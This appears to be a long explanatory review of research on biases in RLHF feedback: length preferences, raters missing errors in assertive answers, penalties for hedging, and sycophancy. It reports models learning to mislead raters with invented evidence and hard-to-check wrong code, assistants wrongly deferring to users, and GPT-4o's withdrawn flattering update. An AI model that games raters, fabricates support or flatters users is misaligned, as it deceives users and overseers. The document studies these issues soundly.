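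They also trained the language model without a reward model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length. The resulting answers beat those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary RLHF achieved 58%, 58% and 63%, so on this measure rewarding length alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

The judges in these comparisons were simulated raters built from OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favour length themselves. But that bias can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length had therefore changed something besides the answers' length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting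 model discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

In a later comparison, length accounted for less of the gain. Hu and colleagues tested the open Tülu 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation, which made their answers longer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points against a fixed set of reference answers and by 7.0 points against references similar in length to its own answers. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.

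Recent reward models seem to depend much less on length than earlier ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.17 for an older model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for four recent ones. On school mathematics problems, it was 0.30 for the older model and close to zero for the others. The prompts and answers differ from those used in 2023, so comparing the results doesn't show precisely how large the decline is.

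The correlation also depends on how it is measured. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the answers to all the general prompts, it averaged 0.32 in absolute value. Pooling mixes differences between answers with differences between questions, some of which call for longer answers than others. In RLHF the language model chooses among possible answers to one question, so the smaller figures are more relevant.

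A preference for length can be weak on average and still show up in particular tasks. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of short moral scenarios, and every model tended to prefer the longer one. This barely affected their accuracy, because the two scenarios differed by only 0.3 words on average. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured wordy solutions to mathematics problems, while some of the best recent models penalised them. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test for models from a large set of human votes, selecting cases in which people had clearly preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted answer.

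### What length does to leaderboards

Leaderboards rank language models by how often people or automated judges prefer their answers. A model can therefore rise by writing more, and some leaderboards now correct for this statistically. The idea is older than the leaderboards. The researchers behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) noticed that raters preferred longer summaries within the permitted range of 24 to 48 tokens. They fitted a formula to the raters' choices that can be written as

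log-odds(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + γ log(length of A / length of B)

where s is the strength of each model and γ is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often A would win at the same length. Suppose that A wins 60% of the time with answers twice as long as B's, and γ is 0.5. The log-odds of A winning are 0.41, of which length accounts for 0.35, so the corrected win rate is about 51%. In the summarisation study, the model trained on human feedback still beat the one trained only on examples at every length.

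AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with an automated judge, applies a similar correction to win rates against reference answers from GPT-4. Hu and colleagues showed how much it matters by having GPT-4 answer the same 805 instructions at five different lengths and also judge the answers.

| Requested length in words | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
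| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Correcting for length moves the longest answers from second place to last. It can also reverse the order of two different models. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, won 34.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4's reference answers. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised this to 56.5%. That would put it ahead of GPT-4, but correcting for length lowers the figure to 42.6%.

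Human raters who compared the same answers preferred Llama's 53.5% of the time, so in this case the correction moved the ranking away from their judgement. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable, and propose instead comparing each answer with a reference of similar length. However, agreement with raters is a good test of a correction only if length does not mislead the raters too.

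Correcting for length does not always change the rankings. To make this correction, Arena-Hard, another leaderboard with an automated judge, keeps the judge's verdicts and adjusts only how they are combined into scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compared several training methods using the corrected scores, and its preferred method stayed ahead of two other ways of controlling length.

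All these corrections remove the statistical effect of length, regardless of its cause. If an answer is longer because it includes a useful example, the correction treats the advantage of the example as an advantage of length.

### A value, a cue or an error

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a rater chooses the longer of two correct answers. The rater may prefer it because it includes a warning about alcohol that the person would want to know. A rater who can't check either answer may instead assume that the longer one is more thorough, which is reasonable if longer answers usually are. Or the longer answer may just repeat itself, and the rater may be impressed by its length. The first choice reflects a value, the second an inference from a cue, and the third an error, but all three produce the same label.

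Developers should respond differently to each case. Removing a preference for useful detail would make the model worse. Inferring thoroughness from length is harmless only while length is a good sign of thoroughness, and it may stop being one once developers have trained a model to write long answers. The preference is simply a mistake only in the third case.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Lamparth and colleagues define length as spurious if an answer's true value does not depend on its length once the prompt and the answer's other measured features are held fixed. They point out that preference data alone cannot establish whether this is true. This is a case of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, because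 deciding which preferences for length are mistakes requires a normative assumption.

### Is it the information?

Hu and colleagues tried to separate length from information. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which rises when a text adds varied material but not when it repeats itself.

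In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. In one, they pasted three copies of an answer together, which tripled its length but left its information mass unchanged. These answers won less than half their comparisons with the originals. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost, even though their information mass was similar to the originals'. In another experiment, they asked for either concise or detailed answers. The concise ones won 16.0% of the time and the detailed ones 65.8%, in line with their information mass. Hu and colleagues conclude that length influences the judge mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

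The experiments rule out a judge that simply counts words. They are weaker evidence about mild padding, because a judge that rejects an obvious defect, such as three identical copies of a text, might still favour an answer with a needless introduction and summary. The theory is also hard to refute. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that the judge will accept an answer, so they have no measure of it apart from the judge's verdicts. When they lengthened the answers from about 700 to 900 words, information mass rose but the win rate fell, and they attributed the fall to lower desirability. Any result that contradicts the predicted effect of information could be explained the same way.

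Even preferring the more informative answer can be a mistake, because that answer may be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied automated judges of answers about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of cases, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

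### What happens with human raters

Hu and colleagues also recruited 25 people from the technology industry who knew language models well. They divided the 805 comparisons into eight parts and gave each part to five people, with the two answers in random order. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under three prompts.

| Prompt asked for | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters | Human raters, references of similar length |
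|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed answers | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 70.2% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

People therefore shared the automated judge's preference for fuller answers, and were even harder on concise ones. But the results separate length from information only for the automated judge, because Hu and colleagues report no human judgements of the repeated or padded answers. Matching the length of the references doesn't separate the two either, because GPT-4 wrote the shorter references from scratch, so they probably contained less information as well as fewer words. The concise answers could have done better against them for either reason.

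People and automated judges can also disagree about length. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer that discussed the question for hundreds of words, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one.

In some settings, length seems to have made little difference to people's judgements. *SAGA* (2026) asked native speakers to compare short continuations of a text by two language models. Icelandic speakers preferred the newer model's version 78% of the time when it was longer and 77% when it was not. Danish speakers preferred it 66% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was not. The samples were small, with only 19 Icelandic and 14 Danish pairs in which it was not longer, and the texts averaged fewer than 20 words. In *EmPO* (2024), people rated the empathy of chatbot replies on four scales, and only some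 of their ratings correlated with length.

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of language models' answers for human raters while holding the content fixed. Researchers could run one with mathematics problems like those in *One Bias After Another*, because a correct solution stays correct when someone compresses it or spells out every step. They would still need a standard for when a rater's preference is a mistake, because a rater who prefers the longer of two correct solutions might find it easier to follow. For reward models, *One Bias After Another* holds that length should make no difference to the score when two answers are equally correct. By that standard, the rater's preference would count as a bias.

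## Do raters mistake confidence for correctness?

Raters may like an assertive tone for its own sake, or the tone may keep them from noticing mistakes. A taste for assertiveness, like a taste for length, is hard to classify as a bias or a reasonable preference, since people who know a subject often do sound sure of themselves. Overlooked mistakes are easier to judge, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on what the rater prefers. Researchers can therefore compare the errors raters report with those a more careful check finds.

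### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether raters mistake confidence for correctness. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some cases, and authoritative and persuasive in others. Further instructions asked for very simple or very complex language. One group of crowdworkers (raters hired through an online platform) scored the quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, and a second group marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

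The table shows the share of answers with factual errors and the share with inconsistencies. An answer is inconsistent if it misrepresents the request, for example by changing a fact from the article it summarises. The table excludes answers in which the model refused to help.

| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
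|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. For every 100 answers in which the researchers found a factual error, the crowdworkers reported about 57 when the tone was cautious and 9 when it was assertive. They also missed most of the repetition in assertive answers, reporting it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Whatever the tone, the two groups' rates stayed within 5 percentage points of each other for irrelevance, bad formatting and self-contradiction, which a reader can usually see without looking anything up.

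Complex language did not hide factual errors in the same way. Crowdworkers reported them in 4% to 5% of answers whether the wording was simple or complex, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex answers.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style. The gap between the two counts of factual errors is 17 percentage points larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The researchers also knew the hypothesis they were testing. In an earlier experiment with a similar procedure, they took the majority verdict of several crowdworkers. If they did so here, individual crowdworkers may have caught more errors than the table suggests.

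The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, which should have made the tone irrelevant. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. At the study's median rate of more than £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes to look for seven kinds of error in two texts. A rater with so little time has to choose which statements to look up, and may skip those that sound certain.

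The evidence that raters like assertiveness for its own sake is weaker. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated (0.68), and cautious answers received the lowest quality scores. But telling the models to sound cautious changed the content of their answers as well as the tone. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it knew little about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. A rater would have good reason to mark that answer down whatever its tone. Hosking and colleagues accept that the causation could run in either direction, since people may also describe an answer as assertive because they think it is good.

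A rater's overall impression of an answer can also affect their search for errors. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked them as less factual.

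Factual errors also had little influence on overall scores. In the earlier experiment, with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. The crowdworkers who gave the scores were not the ones who looked for errors, so they may not have noticed the mistakes.

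### The penalty for expressing uncertainty

If raters reward confidence, preference data should contain more emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public datasets and found emphatic phrases in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

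These differences are small. Raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge and about 48% of those that contained an emphatic phrase. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of the choices came from people. The counts also don't show that the hedges caused the rejections. A writer who hedges may know less, which may make the rest of the answer worse.

A reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedging far more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues had it score short replies, built from common phrases, to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β set to 1, the difference between plain and hedged replies predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. As with length, the raters' real preference was weak by comparison. However,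 replies this short are unlike most of the reward model's training data and may exaggerate the effect.

A rater may have good reason to reject hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models available in 2023 and encouraged them, through prompts, to express their confidence. Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. So a rater who cannot check either answer does better by choosing the emphatic one. Training can make this cue unreliable, as it can with length, because a model can learn to leave out hedges much more easily than it can learn more about the subject.

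People rely on how confident a reply sounds when they have nothing else to go on. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 participants saw questions about obscure capitals and only the opening words of a computer's reply. They had to choose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time after an emphatic opening, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly as often as emphatic ones. People therefore treat a reply without a hedge as confident, even when it contains no emphatic language.

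When other participants received feedback after each question, hedges that matched the computer's accuracy helped them decide correctly 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident but wrong answers among the first 20 questions. That group decided correctly on 76% of those questions and only 86% of the later ones, even though the computer's confidence by then perfectly indicated whether its answers were right.

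### Models' stated confidence after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2. Hedges outnumbered emphatic phrases in the versions without RLHF, and the reverse was true in the versions with it. In a more tentative comparison, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when raters judged their answers equally good. The result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Cohere had also trained its model on preference scores, though by a different method, and the two models differ in many other ways.

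Some researchers study confidence by having the model rate how sure it is from 0 to 10. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour high ratings. They made two copies of an answer, added a line with a confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and compared the reward models' scores. The models consistently scored the copy with the higher confidence above the other, even for answers that had lost their original comparison.

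This is evidence about reward models and only indirectly about raters. Preference datasets rarely include such numbers, as Leng and colleagues note, so raters cannot have taught the preference directly. The reward models may have learned to penalise hedging and extended this to numbers, or they may simply give higher scores to responses that contain high ratings of any kind.

Leng and colleagues then trained two language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and measured calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps. They conclude that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but Llama 3's error fell in 9 of 12 tests. Mistral's error mostly rose, but only slightly.

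On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 41% to 47% during RLHF, while its average stated confidence rose from about 87% to 89%. These confidence figures are the accuracy plus the calibration error, which equals average confidence when a model is overconfident at every level. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed even though the model became slightly more confident, and most of the overconfidence was there before RLHF began.

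In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. Average confidence on TruthfulQA rose to about 99%, while accuracy was 44%. The reward model's preference for high numbers had a large effect only once more of the training answers contained numbers.

When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 model with RLHF alone in 2026, its stated confidence and accuracy also stayed at their starting levels. They changed only when the researchers added a penalty for long answers, which made the model overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, so earlier training may already have raised its confidence. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every round of RLHF makes a model sound more confident.

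### How RLHF changes what raters miss

In the experiments on tone, researchers chose a feature and tested whether raters responded to it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead trained a model with RLHF and measured whether its mistakes were harder to catch.

Their first task was reading comprehension. A model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained two versions of the model. One was trained with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

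For the second task, programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters ran an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. This rule matched raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as raters matched one another (0.63).

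People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on general votes | Programming |
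|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The last row compares answers from before and after training only on questions that the model got wrong both times. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

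The raters tried just as hard when they judged the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Of the 45 readers they first hired, Wen and colleagues had also dismissed 10 for low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued.

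In the reading task, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more persuasive after training. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. Its arguments were more consistent afterwards. It invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up figures about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

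Tone had little to do with the programming results. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training they often passed all of the rater's tests, even though the model had never seen them. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing. In one example, the rater caught the earlier model's wrong program, which passed 58% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed 27%.

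As a control, the researchers repeated the training but rewarded true correctness, which meant giving the right answer in the reading task and passing every available test in programming. The models became more correct, and raters accepted wrong answers much less often than after ordinary training. The harm therefore came from faults in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The control does not separate the raters' own weaknesses from mistakes that a reward model adds when it imitates the raters.

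The most obvious objection is that raters had too little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace, so nobody could read all of it in three minutes. With more time, raters would presumably have caught more of the invented evidence. Wen and colleagues reply that much real feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on each comparison. The model in the first reading experiment was trained on judgements from people without a time limit, and it still misled hurried raters. However, nobody in the study judged the trained models' answers without a time limit, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect would remain.

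The programming result comes from ten students and is only marginally significant (p = 0.049). It also depends on a reward that the researchers designed to imitate raters, though real raters then made the same mistakes. The language models date from 2023 and had 7 billion parameters, so they are weak by current standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but developers also use them for harder work, where raters have more trouble checking the answers.

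The rater error in this study is harder to correct than a fixed preference for assertive answers, which a developer could measure and subtract. The programs had no single feature to subtract. Training rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, including programs that handle simple inputs and fail on the rest. If raters had usually tested very large numbers instead, the same training would have favoured programs that handle large numbers and fail on other inputs. In other tasks, raters might not check a quotation from a long document or a claim that matches their own opinion. More expert raters would check more, but training would still favour answers whose errors are in the parts they don't check.

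The students accepted 30% of the wrong programs written by the original model and 48% of those written by the trained model, even though the problems were the same and they put slightly more effort into the latter. The students' habits had not changed, but training had changed the mistakes they had to find. A developer who measures raters' reliability before training will therefore overestimate how reliable they are afterward.

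## Do raters reward agreement and flattery?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users who need correction or criticism. Unlike length or tone, it depends on the user as well as the answer. For example, telling a student "Your proof is correct" is helpful unless the proof is wrong. To find out whether raters reward sycophancy, researchers have to establish how much each answer agrees with the user and whether the user is right, but early work mostly measured agreement.

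### The evidence from 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five deferred to users. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the preference data.

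"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these human-readable features, so that the log-odds of raters choosing answer A are a weighted sum of the features. A feature counts as +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. The model predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out sample, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

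Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. That is a log-odds difference of 0.24, so the effect of agreement was at most about as large as the advantage of longer answers in WebGPT.

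The agreement feature is broad, however, because GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's preferences and beliefs as well as their biases. A vegetarian recipe matches the preferences of a user who asked for one, but it isn't sycophantic. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it, and many requests don't involve claims that could be true or false. The regression therefore shows that raters like answers that go along with the user, but not that they like such answers when the user is wrong.

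In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

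The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no details and the sycophantic answers made a full case. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer but still favours the sycophantic side. The researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, and they describe no such selection for the corrections. They wanted to test how well raters and reward models resist a very persuasive sycophant. Such answers are probably rare in ordinary preference data.

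Human raters saw only the explained corrections and the sycophantic answers. Five people judged each pair, without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The hardest group includes the claims that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous, which many raters may believe. The researchers also warn that a few of the supposed misconceptions may be true. None of the raters had written the prompts, so a rater who chose the sycophantic answer was not rewarding praise or agreement directed at themselves.

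### When the user is right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three public datasets and kept about 42,000 in which the user made at least one claim. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries and choose among four answers.

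An automated grader built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave every claim a label, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

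| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. So raters do favour agreement somewhat, as Sharma and colleagues found. But the usual account of sycophancy is the stronger claim that raters like agreement for its own sake and that RLHF passes this preference on to the model. If that is right, the more agreeable answer should win more often than it loses in every dataset, even when the user is wrong.

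The next table shows the margins for several kinds of claim.

| Claims in the conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
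| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the user was right, raters in all three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer, as they should. When a conversation involved an invalid claim and a moral or interpersonal matter, Chatbot Arena raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data can reward unwarranted agreement, but only for certain combinations of claims, users and instructions.

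The contrast in the last row is large but imprecise. Each conversation is labeled by its least valid claim and can cover several subjects, so in a conversation counted as moral, the invalid claim may be about something else. The researchers say only that each group contains more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 the margin of error would be roughly 15 points. The result also depends on who judges whether a moral claim is invalid. In tests, the grader's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three of the researchers in 92% of cases. This shows that the grader applies their standard consistently, but other people might judge the same claims differently.

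The size of a margin also depends on how often the two answers differ in agreeableness. Among American raters in Community Alignment, the margin was +3.4 for valid factual claims and +10.1 for invalid ones, but the answers were equally agreeable in 80% of the valid cases and only 52% of the invalid ones. When the answers did differ, these raters chose the more agreeable one about 60% of the time in both cases. A smaller margin therefore need not mean a weaker preference, though the figures for invalid claims rest on just 125 choices, too few to settle whether these raters favor agreement more when it is unwarranted.

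The same problem affects the study's most direct measure of sycophancy. The grader flagged an answer for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. Preferred answers were flagged more often than rejected ones, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the preference for agreement weakens when agreement is unwarranted. However, in at least 80% of pairs the grader flagged both answers or neither. When it flagged only one, raters chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are only slightly below the 59% for agreement of all kinds.

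Raters reacted more strongly against answers that wrongly contradicted them or the user they stood in for. When only one of two answers strongly challenged a valid claim, raters chose that answer 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Chatbot Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. Part of raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of answers that dispute valid claims.

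All these figures depend on the automated grader. Two other graders, built on different models, also found positive margins in all three datasets, between 7 and 11 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and between 1 and 4 in Community Alignment. But when judging which of two answers was more agreeable, or whether they were equal, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs. If their mistakes are random, the real margins are larger than the measured ones. Mistakes about which claims are valid would also blur the difference between warranted and unwarranted agreement.

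Preference data could teach a reward model to favor agreement in general, even if raters reward it only when it is warranted. Suppose most users in a dataset make correct claims and raters rightly prefer the answers that confirm them. A reward model could learn to check the claims or to favor agreement regardless of whether they are correct. The second pattern is much easier to learn, as length was for the reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the three datasets to test it.

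Sycophancy in a finished model is weak evidence about its raters, because it can have other causes. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed. The prompt can also increase sycophancy without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately an average of 7 percentage points more often.

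### The rater's role

The raters in the three datasets had different tasks. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers from two models. Community Alignment recruited raters in several countries to study how their values differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever answer they like, while a Community Alignment rater may think more deliberately about values.

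Raters' preference for agreement also depends on how the user behaves. The researchers' grader recorded whether each user seemed open to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement was 21.8 points when users made valid claims but seemed to want only validation, and −3.5 points when they made invalid claims but invited criticism. People who ask for criticism therefore seem to value it, at least a little. In HH-RLHF, the margin for invalid claims from users who invited criticism was still +6.7 points, so the crowdworkers did not follow the user's wishes in the same way.

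As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing with the user rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it stayed close to zero. Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF may differ because people with a serious problem of their own want reassurance, whereas a crowdworker playing the user can judge the answer with more detachment.

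These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the rater's role, because the conversations also differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who resist disagreement. Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and about how users see themselves. Language doesn't explain its small margin, which was +0.7 among the English conversations alone. None of the studies gave the same answers to raters in different roles, which a clean test would require.

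### Users who rate their own conversations

In a 2026 *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied advice about personal relationships. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the study found that AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than other people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical, and that users can prefer and trust such advice. Users who trust flattering advice are unlikely to rate it poorly, so developers who rely on their ratings may never learn that anything is wrong.

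In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and other colleagues looked for excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. It was slightly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets. The margins in the Meta study were also modest, but neither result shows what happens when a developer gives users' reactions more weight.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that the new version was fawning. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users can give an answer. The company considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

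Besides adding the thumbs ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If this is right, the fault lay partly in the balance between that signal and the thumbs ratings, which may have encouraged flattery.

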